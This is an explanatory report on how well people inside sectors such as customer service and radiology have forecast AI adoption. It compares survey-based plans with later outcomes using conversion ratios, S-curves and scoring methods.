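# How accurate sector insiders have been about AI adoption

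## What insiders forecast, and how a forecast is compared with the outcome

Researchers and trade magazines often ask people and firms in a field, such as call-centre managers, doctors, police chiefs, lawyers and trucking firms, when AI will reach it. Their answers appear in government papers, investors' plans and estimates of how many jobs a country will lose. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), for instance, surveyed employers and found that 73% planned to speed up the automation of tasks by 2030 and 41% expected to cut staff whose skills had gone out of date. Those forecasts cannot be checked for years, but many older ones can now be compared with what happened, to see how often people in a field are right about how fast AI will arrive there.

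An insider is anyone who works in, manages, buys for or supplies the sector in question. Forecasters from elsewhere, such as AI researchers and economists, are outsiders. The basic reason to ask insiders, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), is that nobody, including AI companies, knows enough to predict how AI will affect every part of the economy, but some people know a good deal about their own part. Whether their forecasts deserve extra weight depends on how accurate their past ones were.

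Businesses have predicted their AI use reasonably well over short periods. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the AI use that US businesses expected with the use they reported six months later. The average miss was within 2 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. However, only about 5% of US businesses used AI in early 2024, so a 2-point miss would be two-fifths of the total. Businesses at first overestimated their AI use, then briefly underestimated it.

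### Who makes the forecast

Practitioners are the people who do the work, such as phone agents, lawyers and drivers. They know which parts of the job are awkward and how often unusual cases come up. They may also know about AI use that their bosses have missed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, mentions early surveys in which a fair amount of workplace use of generative AI (models that produce text, images or speech, in wide use since late 2022) went on without management's knowledge or approval. But practitioners seldom see the budget, and their own jobs are at stake, which could bias their forecasts in either direction.

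Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia because managers and buyers decide what to purchase and so know the plans. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's headcount over the past three years, yet on average they expected it to cut headcount by 0.7% over the next three. US employees, answering the same question, expected a rise of 0.5%. The executives came from four countries and the employees from one, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency drive, whereas soon after generative AI became popular, firms worried about security had reason to keep quiet about it.

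Suppliers build or sell the technology, so they know what it can do in testing and when their engineers hope to release it, which buyers cannot easily find out. They also use the dates they announce to raise money and win customers, so their forecasts are partly advertising.

Trade bodies can survey hundreds of member firms at once, but their knowledge is second-hand, and they have an interest in looking useful to members and lawmakers. Yotzov and colleagues collected three British figures that differ widely. An official survey put AI use at 9% of firms in 2023. The Confederation of British Industry, working with the London School of Economics, found that 25% had made specific AI investments by 2024, and the Institute of Directors found 49% using AI in 2025. The surveys covered different years and asked different questions, so the gap can't all be put down to exaggeration.

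### What they forecast

A plan to adopt AI concerns the speaker's own organisation and has a deadline. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses in a fortnightly survey whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% were using it and 20% to 23% expected to be within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

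Market researchers have studied such plans for decades, mostly with consumers. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) lists the conditions under which a stated intention is useful for forecasting: the purchase is important, the person answering makes the decision, has a plan, can carry it out and reports it honestly, and new information is unlikely to change it. A family replacing its car meets most of these conditions. A firm planning an AI project often fails to meet the last one, because the products change within months, and sometimes it can't carry out its plan.

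Predictions that AI will replace jobs are less specific. They usually concern a whole occupation, the speaker has very little control over the outcome, and the deadline may be ten years away or missing. Employers who expected staff cuts in the World Economic Forum's survey made somewhat more specific predictions, since each answered for its own staff.

Launch-date forecasts come mostly from suppliers, who promise that a product will be on sale, or a vehicle on the road, by a certain year. These forecasts can be checked only if the supplier has said what counts as a launch, because a test vehicle with a safety driver can be on the road years before a paid service without one.

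The remaining kind of forecast is a predicted share of work, such as "AI will handle half of our enquiries in three years". To check it, someone must count all the enquiries and those that went to the AI, and decide how to count an enquiry that the AI starts and a person finishes.

### Levels of adoption

Much of the confusion about whether a forecast came true comes from the word "adopt". On an imaginary street of 100 households, thirty have bought a robot vacuum cleaner, twenty-five have used it at least once, and twelve run it every week. Those twelve still do the stairs and corners by hand, so robots do about 8% of the street's vacuuming. One household has stopped employing a human cleaner. If a neighbour predicted two years ago that thirty households "would go over to robots", the forecast was right if it meant buying a robot, but too high by twenty-nine if it meant no longer employing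 a cleaner.

AI adoption at work has the same levels, and the figures for them differ just as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers the later levels for the winter of 2025–26, and Allen covers the earlier levels for the end of 2025.

| Level of adoption | The street | AI in the US, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 30 households | 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI (Allen) |
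| Used at all | 25 households | 18% of firms use AI; 41% of workers use generative AI at work (Allen) |
| Used regularly | 12 households | 12% of workers used generative AI daily in the previous week (Allen) |
| Share of the work done | 8% of vacuuming | 57% of firms using AI apply it in three or fewer business functions, a rough proxy (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) |
| Jobs replaced | 1 cleaner | 2% of firms report AI-related cuts in employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) |

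Suppose a manager predicted in 2023 that half of American business would be using AI by the end of 2025. By then, 18% of firms used AI, but 78% of workers had an employer that did, so the forecast was far too high for firms and too low for workers. Much of the difference arises because firms with 250 or more employees, the heaviest users of AI, make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. Both counts are valid, but the manager didn't specify which one the forecast referred to, and a forecast can be tested fairly only against data on the level the forecaster named.

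Agricultural economists faced this problem long before AI. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced how American farmers switched from ordinary seed to higher-yielding hybrids from the 1930s on. Almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was well above the share of corn land planted with it.

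### The S-curve

In almost every region that Griliches examined, the hybrid share of corn land rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it neared a final level. Economists call this the S-curve of diffusion and usually write it as a logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

A(t) is the share using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The speed of adoption is set by b, and m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. In Griliches's data, hybrid seed went from 12% to 88% of the land in four years when b was 1, and in eight years when b was 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives ln[A / (K − A)] = b(t − m), a straight line in t, so anyone with past figures and a guess at K can estimate b and m by fitting a line.

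*Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reports that, for corn, the curve accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each of 132 farming districts. It also describes Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, half of the larger firms had adopted an innovation after 7.8 years, but this time ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology.

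AI adoption has followed the curve less closely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of which jobs AI agents might affect, fits a logistic curve to nine annual figures on company use of AI, published by the consulting firm McKinsey for 2017 to 2025. The curve accounts for only 70% of the variation. One possible reason is that the curve's ceiling moves. Griliches warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) includes a moving ceiling in its growth equation, dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u), where y is a technology's output, demand or performance, r is its growth rate, and the ceiling u rises as related technologies develop. The model is theoretical, but language models that improve every few months do look like a case of a rising u.

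Early data on the curve contain almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose two technologies start at 2% adoption with b = 0.7, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other 30%. After two years they stand at 7.6% and 6.7%, a gap that most surveys could not detect. After six years they stand at 58% and 25%.

The same mistake about timing also produces a larger error in the middle of the curve than at the start. Suppose a forecaster has everything right except that the whole curve comes a year later than forecast, with K = 100% and b = 1. Three years before the forecast midpoint, the forecast is 4.7% and actual use is 1.8%, a gap of about 3 percentage points. At the forecast midpoint, the forecast is 50% and actual use is 27%, a gap of 23 points.

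In Stokey's account of the corn study, when adoption began depended largely on the seed companies and research stations, while how fast and how far it went depended on the farmers. Alabama farmers adopted hybrids late because good hybrids for the South hardly existed until the mid-1940s. If AI is similar, suppliers should be better judges of when a usable product will exist, and buyers of how fast it will spread afterwards.

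### Scoring a forecast

In an invented example, a hotel association surveys 200 hotels in January 2021 about software that answers guests' emails. Twenty hotels, or 10%, already use it. Another 60 say they will by January 2023, so the planned share is 30% of all respondents. In January 2023, 44 hotels, or 22%, use the software.

The error in percentage points is the forecast minus the outcome. The managers' answers implied 10 + 30 = 40% and the outcome was 22%, so the forecast was 18 points too high.

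The conversion ratio relates the rise in use to the rise that people planned:

c = (A_t − A_0) / P

A_0 is actual use at the start, A_t is actual use at the deadline and P is the planned share. For the hotels, c = (22 − 10) / 30 = 0.4. A ratio of 1 means use rose by as much as insiders planned, and a ratio above 1 means it rose by more.

Slip is the time between the date forecast for an event and the date it happened. If hotel use reaches 40% in July 2024, the slip is 1.5 years. An event that still has not happened has only a minimum slip, which grows every year.

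P is easy to get wrong because a press release may describe the sixty hotels as 30% of all respondents or as 33% of those not yet using the software. Dividing by 33 instead of 30 would lower the ratio to 0.36. The Census Bureau's question raises a different difficulty, because firms that expect to be using AI in six months include those that already use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports 18% of firms using AI and 22% expecting to, so the planned rise is about 4 points, after subtracting any firms that plan to stop.

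The ratio also doesn't measure the share of planners who followed through. The 24 new users among the hotels might be 15 of the 60 planners and 9 of the 120 managers who had no plan. Armstrong and colleagues note that in many studies of consumers, most purchases came from people who had reported no plan to buy, because that group was so large. The ratio could therefore be 1 even if hardly any planners followed through. Only a panel survey, which goes back to the same respondents, can show how many did.

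An error of 18 points is hard to judge without a baseline, a simple forecast made without insiders. Suppose hotel use had risen from 4% to 10% in the two years before the survey. Two baselines would then have been more accurate than the managers. Continuing the trend gives 16% for January 2023, which is 6 points too low, and assuming no change gives 10%, which is 12 points too low.

Real intentions have sometimes done better than that. Armstrong and colleagues tested four ways of turning stated intentions into sales forecasts, using data on French cars, American cars in two periods and American wireless subscriptions. Every method beat an extrapolation of past sales on every data set, and averaging the four cut the error by about a third. An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars found the opposite for cars and houses, so the evidence is mixed. Forecasters can also use records of past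 purchases to correct the raw answers. For example, the hotel association could multiply its next planned share by 0.4, which would work as long as the ratio stayed the same.

Forecasts that come with a probability can be compared with the outcome using the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one hotelier gave an 80% chance that more than 30% of hotels would use the software by the deadline, and another gave 30%. If that did not happen, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.09. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecast that names a year but no probability cannot be given a Brier score.

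### Faults in the data

Outcomes are also measured with surveys, and Yotzov and colleagues report that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. This is partly because of who answers. Managers who are interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and when researchers pay respondents, some are not managers at all. Yotzov and colleagues cite research finding that up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which runs the American part of their survey, does not pay respondents and checks their identities.

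Samples also change. Most long-running polls are repeated surveys, which put the same questions to a different sample each time, so readers can compare groups but not follow individuals. If 40% of large firms and 10% of small ones use AI, a sample split evenly between large and small firms gives 25%. A later sample that is four-fifths large firms gives 34%, which could be reported as a jump in adoption even though no firm has changed its behaviour. The share of employers planning to speed up automation fell from 80% in the World Economic Forum's 2023 edition to 73% in 2025. Some employers may have changed their minds, or different employers may have answered.

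A forecast can also look wrong because the survey question changed. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Hardly any of the increase was new use. A business that had correctly forecast its use under the old question would seem to have forecast far too low under the new one. No single correction makes the old and new figures comparable, since Allen calculates that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. For two years the low figures under the old question had led several researchers to conclude that AI was spreading slowly among firms. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the wording caused most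 of the apparent gap between AI use reported by firms and by their workers.

The worst forecasting questions ask what people can "envision". A lawyer who sees a one in twenty chance of software replacing junior staff within ten years can honestly answer "yes". A journalist who then writes that most lawyers expect it is reporting a possibility as a forecast. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, concluded that questions about intentions give more useful information when people answer with probabilities than with yes or no. Armstrong and colleagues cite similar findings for an eleven-point probability scale that the economist Juster devised in the 1960s.

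Selective memory also distorts judgments of insiders' accuracy. People keep quoting bold forecasts that failed, especially those made by someone famous, and forget dull ones that came true. They also forget forecasts that were too low, because nobody feels misled by a technology that arrives early. Anyone who judges insiders by the examples that come to mind will therefore find them foolish and nearly always too optimistic. The remedy, though tedious, is to list the forecasts before looking up any outcomes and then score all of them.

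## Customer service: plans to adopt within 18 months

Customer service offers the clearest test of insiders' forecasts because it has been surveyed repeatedly. Salesforce, which supplies software to sales and service teams, has run six surveys since late 2018 on how service organisations use AI. The first also asked about plans to adopt AI within 18 months, and the second came soon after that period ended.

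Salesforce surveyed 3,525 people in customer service between 27 November and 15 December 2018 for the third edition of its *State of Service*. The AI figures come from the decision makers among them (vice presidents, directors and team leaders), so the figures for planned use are forecasts by managers and buyers about their own organisations. Of these decision makers, 24% said their organisation already used AI, and another 34% said it planned to within 18 months. For AI chatbots, the figures were 23% and 31%. Salesforce reports their total as 53% because it added them before rounding.

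The 18 months ran out around June 2020. Salesforce's next survey ran from 21 August to 26 September 2020, so late planners had a little extra time. According to Salesforce's *State of Service* (2020), 32% of decision makers now used AI and 38% used chatbots. The conversion ratios, the rise in use divided by the planned share, are:

AI: (32 − 24) / 34 = 8 / 34 ≈ 0.24

Chatbots: (38 − 23) / 31 = 15 / 31 ≈ 0.48

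AI use rose by about a quarter of what managers had planned, and chatbot use by about half, or exactly half if the planned rise was 30 points, as the 53% total implies. The managers' forecast was 26 percentage points too high for AI and 15 too high for chatbots. A forecast of no change would have been 8 points too low for AI and 15 too low for chatbots, making it more accurate than the managers' forecast for AI and equally accurate for chatbots.

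### How far to trust the ratios

The 2018 and 2020 samples had different mixes of countries. The American share fell from 20% to 7%, and the Indian share fell from 8% to 4%. In 2018, American decision makers reported the lowest chatbot use of any country, 7%, and Indian decision makers reported the highest, 40%. If decision makers were spread across countries in the same proportions as the rest of the sample, giving these two countries their 2020 weights would raise the 2018 chatbot figure from 23% to about 25% and lower the ratio to just over 0.4.

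Salesforce also asked about "AI chatbots" in 2018 but reported on "chatbots" in 2020, noting that AI often powers them. Some of the 38% may have been using scripted menus, which is another reason to treat 0.5 as an upper limit.

The pandemic should have pushed the ratios up. In the 2020 survey, 54% of service professionals reported more cases and only 19% reported more staff, while 78% of decision makers had bought new technology because of the pandemic. Although it may also have delayed some projects, since managers had to send whole call centres home, the extra workload gave them an unusually strong reason to install chatbots. Even so, half of the planned rise did not happen.

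As a seller, Salesforce also has an interest in high numbers. Respondents came from outside panels and did not know who was paying for the survey, which limits the bias this could cause. Inflated plans in 2018 would lower the ratio and inflated use in 2020 would raise it, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Salesforce's interest is easier to see in how it presented the results. In 2018 it projected that AI use would grow by 143%. In its announcement of the 2020 results, *Customer Service in 2020 and Beyond* (2020), it reported that AI adoption had grown by 32%, which is easy to confuse with the 32% of organisations using it. Two years later it misreported its own series, as the next edition shows.

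### The same question after 2020

The fifth edition of Salesforce's *State of Service* reported that AI use rose 88%, from 24% in 2020 to 45% in mid-2022. The 24% figure was from 2018. Use in 2020 was 32%, so the increase since then was 41%. The press summary, *78% of Customer Service Agents Struggle with Speed vs. Quality*, repeated the mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported use of AI | Whom Salesforce counted |
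|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2018 | 3,525 | 24% | Decision makers |
| Aug–Sept 2020 | 7,095 | 32% | Decision makers |
| May–June 2022 | 8,050 | 45% | Decision makers |
| Dec 2023–Jan 2024 | 5,550 | 49% fully implemented, 30% experimenting | All service professionals |
| Apr–June 2025 | 6,500 | 69% any form, 39% AI agents | All service professionals |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | 3,075 | 85% any form, 66% AI agents | All service professionals |

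The managers of 2018 had in effect forecast 58% use for mid-2020. Two years later, use was still 13 points short. It passed 58% before January 2024 if the experimenters in the sixth edition of Salesforce's *State of Service* count as users, and between January 2024 and spring 2025 if they do not. The forecast was therefore between two and five years early. Generative AI had arrived by the time use passed 58%, so some of the organisations that brought it to that level were using a kind of AI that nobody had been planning to buy in 2018.

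The type of organisation in the sample may also have changed. Salesforce groups respondents by how they rate their own customers' satisfaction, and those who rate it excellent rose from 28% of the sample in 2018 to 49% in the 2023–24 survey. In 2018 these organisations were 2.9 times as likely to use AI as the weakest group. Service may really have improved that much, but if the panels attracted more confident companies, some of the growth in the table reflects who was surveyed rather than a real increase.

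### AI agents: a forecast that was too low

In Salesforce's 2025 survey for the seventh edition of *State of Service*, 39% of service professionals said that their organisation used AI agents, software that can take actions such as changing an order instead of only supplying information. Another 34% expected their organisation to use them within two years, and 12% within five. Only 6% did not expect their organisation to use them at all.

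That amounts to a forecast of 73% by spring 2027. About ten months into the two years, Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) reported 66%, while a steady climb towards 73% would have reached only 53%. The conversion ratio was already 27 / 34 ≈ 0.79. If use kept growing at the same pace, it passed 73% around the summer of 2026, most of a year early.

The sample changed again, from 40 countries to 13, and the 2026 country counts add up to 3,450 people although Salesforce surveyed 3,075, so nobody outside the company can reweight them properly. Suppliers have also had an incentive to call older products "agents". But other evidence supports the reported rise. Mitchell (2026), in *Two in Every Three Customer Service Teams Now Use AI Agents*, puts Salesforce's own AI agent deals at more than 29,000, which makes the rise plausible but also shows how much the company stands to gain from it. Futurum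 Group's *Has Agentic AI in Customer Service Finally Delivered on Its Promise?* (2026) reports a separate survey of 820 people who choose AI platforms, which found customer support to be the leading use of generative AI, at 56%.

Insiders who overestimated their adoption of AI in 2018 seem to have underestimated it in 2025. One likely reason is that the new systems can work from a company's existing help pages, whereas older chatbots needed someone to write an answer for each question. Also, 69% of organisations used some form of AI by 2025, so many had already done part of the work.

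### Will AI handle half of all cases by 2027?

The 2025 respondents also estimated that AI resolved 30% of service cases that year and expected it to resolve 50% by 2027. The 2026 edition reported that AI completed 40% of "case resolution interactions involving AI" on its own. This figure can't be compared directly with the forecast, because it is a share of interactions involving AI and the forecast was a share of all cases. If AI were involved in half of all cases, for example, it would have resolved 20% of the total, and it could reach 40% only if it were involved in every case.

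The 30% starting point is also doubtful. Representatives at organisations without AI agents described 23% of their cases as highly complex, against 26% at organisations with them. If the two groups started with the same mix of cases and AI agents took none of the highly complex ones, the agents removed about 12 of every 100 cases, because 23 is 26% of about 88. If they had removed 30, the highly complex share would have been about a third. The estimate of 12% is far below 30%, though it is rough, because organisations without AI agents may use other AI and the two groups may have differed from the start.

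Customers' answers also point to low figures. In the winter of 2023–24, service professionals at organisations with self-service tools, such as help pages and chatbots, estimated that these solved 54% of customers' issues. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, self-service had fully resolved only 14% of issues, and only 36% of those customers called "very simple" (Gartner, 2024). The questions differed, but their wording can hardly explain a nearly fourfold difference. People inside the sector seem to count a customer who gives up, or who phones the next day, as a success.

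Company-run AI will therefore probably finish less than the forecast 50% of all cases by 2027. The forecast could be nearly right if it included cases that customers solve with outside AI tools. Gartner (2026) found that in early 2026 customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot during their latest service problem. Managers cannot count the cases that customers solve this way because those cases never reach the company.

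### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner sells research and advice to managers and suppliers. Its analysts are outsiders by the definition used here, but they constantly survey insiders, and many service managers use their numbers to plan. Their most repeated forecast for the sector is that by 2020 customers would manage "85% of their relationships with the enterprise without interacting with a human" (quoted in Digital Leadership Associates, 2018). The blogger Craig Bailey traced it to a brochure for a 2011 Gartner event.

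The forecast began to change almost at once. By May 2011, The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020* (2011), a marketing blog post, had replaced the customers with corporate buyers and the human with a salesperson. That version is about sales, and a buyer who never meets a salesperson may still call the helpline.

How wrong the original 85% forecast was depends on the meaning of "relationships". Gartner (2020) surveyed more than 6,000 customers in the target year and found that only 13% had resolved their issue entirely through self-service. By that measure, the forecast was 72 percentage points too high. If every online order and balance check counts as managing a relationship, the forecast may have been close, but there is no way to check. The share of issues resolved in self-service had risen only to 14% by late 2023.

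In 2019 Gartner reported that 91% of organisations planned to deploy AI within three years. In 2022 Salesforce found that 45% of service organisations were using it. If the 91% included existing users, and Salesforce's 24% is a fair starting point, the conversion ratio was (45 − 24) / (91 − 24) ≈ 0.31. This ratio mixes Gartner and Salesforce data, so it deserves less weight than the ratios from Salesforce alone, but it falls between them.

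A Gartner forecast from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, has done better. Gartner expected AI to automate 10% of call-centre representatives' interactions by 2026, up from about 1.6% (CIO Dive, 2022). That is close to the 12% estimated above and to the 7% of customers who told Gartner in early 2026 that they had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. If the service professionals' 30% is right, however, the forecast was much too low.

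In the same release, Gartner (2022) forecast a saving in labour costs of $80 billion in 2026. It put the number of representatives worldwide at about 17 million, so the saving would be roughly $4,700 each. Some of it could come from staff companies never hired, which makes it hard to measure. Even so, the forecast is large for a sector in which most organisations had still not cut staff because of AI by October 2025.

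Gartner's newer forecasts are mixed on whether AI will save money. In March 2025 it predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common service issues without a person by 2029 and cut operating costs by 30%, according to the AI supplier Maven AGI (2026). In January 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2030 each issue resolved by generative AI would cost more than $3, above the cost of many offshore representatives. The forecasts could both come true if AI is cheap for common problems and expensive for the rest, but a manager who read only one would plan very differently depending on which it was.

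### Jobs cut, kept and refilled

In 2018, 78% of service decision makers told Salesforce that AI should never replace human interaction, and 27% of representatives worried that it would eliminate their jobs. Neither group gave a date, and the decision makers' answer was as much a wish as a prediction. But both groups mostly expected people to stay in customer service, and so far they have been right.

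Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the standard counterexample. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. By autumn 2025 Klarna had begun rehiring people after trying to rely on AI alone, CX Network reported. The figure for chats may well have been accurate, but the staffing estimate is weaker, because if the AI takes the short, easy chats, its share of the work is smaller than its share of the chats.

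Salesforce cut its support workforce by more than 40%, from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive, and its chief executive credited AI agents. The cut was real, but Salesforce sells those agents and so benefits from crediting them.

Most organisations did much less. Gartner (2025) found that in October 2025, 20% of 321 service managers had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. In a survey of the same size that autumn, published the following April, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. Another 63% were gradually shrinking their front line by not replacing people who left. The 63% is hard to reconcile with the 20% unless many managers did not attribute the unfilled posts to AI or had only just begun leaving them unfilled. A survey that counts only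 layoffs would miss most of the decline in staff.

Official employment figures would include both kinds of cut, but they also fall when a company moves its call centre abroad or sells less, so even a steep drop would not show that AI was responsible. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in projections published in 2025, put the number of American customer service representatives at roughly 2.8 million in 2024 and expected about 5% fewer by 2034, a much slower decline than the cut at Salesforce. Gartner (2026) attributes most of the sector's recent cuts to general economic conditions more than to automation.

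Gartner expects half of the organisations that planned large job cuts to drop those plans by 2027 (Gartner (2025)), and half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts to rehire for similar work, under other job titles, by the same year. The rehiring forecast will be difficult to score, because someone must decide which new job titles cover the old work. Gartner also predicts that no Fortune 500 company will have eliminated human customer service by 2028 (Gartner (2025)). That forecast is nearly certain to come true, since it fails only if a company eliminates human service entirely.

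### Why plans and use came apart

Chatbots handled the easy cases first. BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot* describes a Gartner survey from the winter of 2022–23 in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A return follows a few fixed rules, while a billing dispute may require someone to read three months of account history and decide whether to give a refund. A manager who sees a chatbot handle returns in its first weeks will naturally expect it to take on other requests just as quickly. Newer AI agents can do more of the complicated work, but only if they have access to the accounts.

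That access is the second obstacle. To cancel an order, an AI agent needs the customer's identity, the order, the payment and the stock record, which are often in separate systems. In 2025, 44% of service managers who used AI told Salesforce that disconnected technology had delayed or limited their projects, and 51% of service managers said the same of security concerns. In 2026, 59% of managers called the state of their data a major blocker, compared with 72% of the operations staff who look after the systems. The managers make the plans but seem to know less about what will delay them, so a survey of operations staff might have produced a better forecast.

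In 2018, 58% of decision makers expected to be using AI within 18 months, but only 39% had a completely defined AI strategy, so at least 19 percentage points of the forecast came from organisations that had not finished deciding what to use AI for. Pressure from executives probably adds to such plans. According to Gartner (2026), 91% of service managers felt pressure from executives to implement AI by October 2025, and a manager under that pressure has little to gain from answering "no plans".

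Managers control customers' behaviour less than any other part of the forecast. The share of organisations with a chatbot rose from 38% in 2020 to 73% in early 2024, but the share of customers who had used one in their latest service interaction was 8% in early 2023 and 7% in early 2026. In the later survey, 49% of customers said they would have been willing to use one. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% considered access to a person essential when a company uses generative AI. According to customers in Gartner (2025), 60% of representatives fail to point them towards self-service.

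Service professionals misjudge this reluctance. In 2026, 65% of them believed that their customers fully trusted AI, but a separate consumer survey cited by Salesforce (2026) found that about 44% of consumers trusted it with their service needs. Managers nevertheless expect customers to become more willing to use AI. In April and May 2026, Gartner surveyed 199 managers, whose AI spending had risen by 38% while their total budgets had grown by 2%. They ranked phone and live chat as their most valuable channels but expected generative AI chatbots to rank first within two years. Unless customers start using those chatbots far more than they did in early 2026, this forecast will be too high as well.

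## Radiology: what radiologists expected and what happened in clinics

Radiologists interpret X-rays, mammograms and CT and MRI scans, and they were among the first professionals to hear that AI would take over their work. In November and December 2018, the European Society of Radiology emailed about 24,000 members to ask what they expected of AI. Radiologists made up 94% of the 675 people who completed the survey, so the answers are practitioners' forecasts, some about their own plans and some about the whole profession.

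In the survey reported in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019), about 20% of radiologists already used AI in clinical practice and another 30% planned to. Most of the other questions looked five to ten years ahead. On the number of radiology jobs, 32% expected AI to lead to more, 23% expected fewer and 44% expected no effect. The radiologists had no common forecast about the workload of writing reports, with 38% expecting less work and 37% expecting more.

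### The European surveys of 2022 and 2024

The society surveyed its members again in early 2022, this time about their experience with AI, and in early 2024 it repeated most of the 2018 questions. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2022 results, and *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2024 results.

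| | Late 2018 | Early 2022 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed replies | 675 | 690 | 572 |
| Radiologists among them | 94% | 100% | 61% |
| Use AI in the clinic | 20.4% | 40.0% have practical experience | 47.9% |
| Plan to use it | 30.4% | 13.3% intend to acquire tools | 25.3% |
| Expect less reporting work | 38% | not asked | 32% |
| Expect more reporting work | 37% | not asked | 47% |
| Expect fewer jobs | 23% | not asked | 28% |
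| Expect more jobs | 32% | not asked | 20% |

The conversion ratio from 2018 to 2024 is:

(47.9 − 20.4) / 30.4 = 27.5 / 30.4 ≈ 0.90

The radiologists' plans implied that 51% would use AI, 3 percentage points more than actually did. A forecast of no change would have been 27 points too low. But in customer service, AI use rose only about a quarter as much as managers had planned.

However, those managers had given themselves 18 months, while the 2018 question to radiologists set no deadline. It offered only "yes", "no" and "no, but planning to utilise". The ratio therefore depends on when it is checked. By early 2022 it was about 0.64. If use rose at a constant rate between the first two surveys, it gained about 9 points in the first 18 months, for a ratio of 0.3, only slightly better than in customer service. The radiologists were about right on how many of them would adopt AI, but it took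 them five years.

The samples also differ, since radiologists and trainees made up 98% of respondents in 2018 but 76% in 2024, when the society also invited radiographers, who operate the scanners. If the other 2024 respondents were half as likely to use AI as the radiologists and trainees, 54% of radiologists and trainees used it and the ratio was 1.1. If the others were one and a half times as likely to use it, the figures were 43% and 0.74. Only 2% to 3% of members answered each survey, and they were probably keener on AI than the rest, so actual use was probably lower in every year.

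"Use" is a broad term here too, and many of the users may have had one tool that came with a scanner or that a colleague was trying out. In 2024 only 9% of respondents said their department had a dedicated AI budget, and 62% said it had none.

### Less work for some

In 2018, 38% of survey respondents expected AI to reduce their reporting workload. Becker and colleagues gave the figure as 51%, which is the share among only those who expected any effect. By 2022, 185 of the radiologists with clinical experience used AI to help with diagnosis. Of these, 23% had seen a significant reduction in their workload and 70% had not. The 38% was too high if it referred to the tools of 2022, though the forecast period had up to six years left.

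Tools that move urgent scans, such as those with a suspected brain bleed, to the top of the list did better. Of 111 radiologists who used them, 23% found them very helpful for reducing workload and 62% moderately helpful.

Breast radiologists who haven't used AI still expect more of it than its users report. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a study, published in August 2026, of 215 members of the US-based Society of Breast Imaging. In the study, 59% of non-users expected AI to reduce the number of women called back for more tests, while 35% of users reported that it had. For biopsies the figures were 36% and 9%, and for burnout 56% and 29%. The two groups are different people, and the non-users may work in clinics where AI would help more.

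Radiologists were also only partly right about where AI would be used. In 2018, 62% expected breast imaging to be among the fields most affected, a larger share than for any other field. By 2024, 39% of respondents used certified AI tools for CT, 24% for ordinary X-rays and 13% for mammography. Most respondents do not read mammograms, so this comparison makes the forecast look worse than it was, but CT did become the main use.

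### Two figures from one American survey

The American College of Radiology surveyed US radiologists in April and May 2020. Writers have since quoted its findings that about 30% of radiologists used AI and that about 11% used it to interpret images.

The first figure comes from the college's own paper. Ridley reports in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* that 1,861 people responded and that 493, or 33.5%, used AI. Since 493 is only 26.5% of 1,861, the 33.5% must be a share of the roughly 1,470 people who answered that question. "About 30%" is a fair summary of the two percentages.

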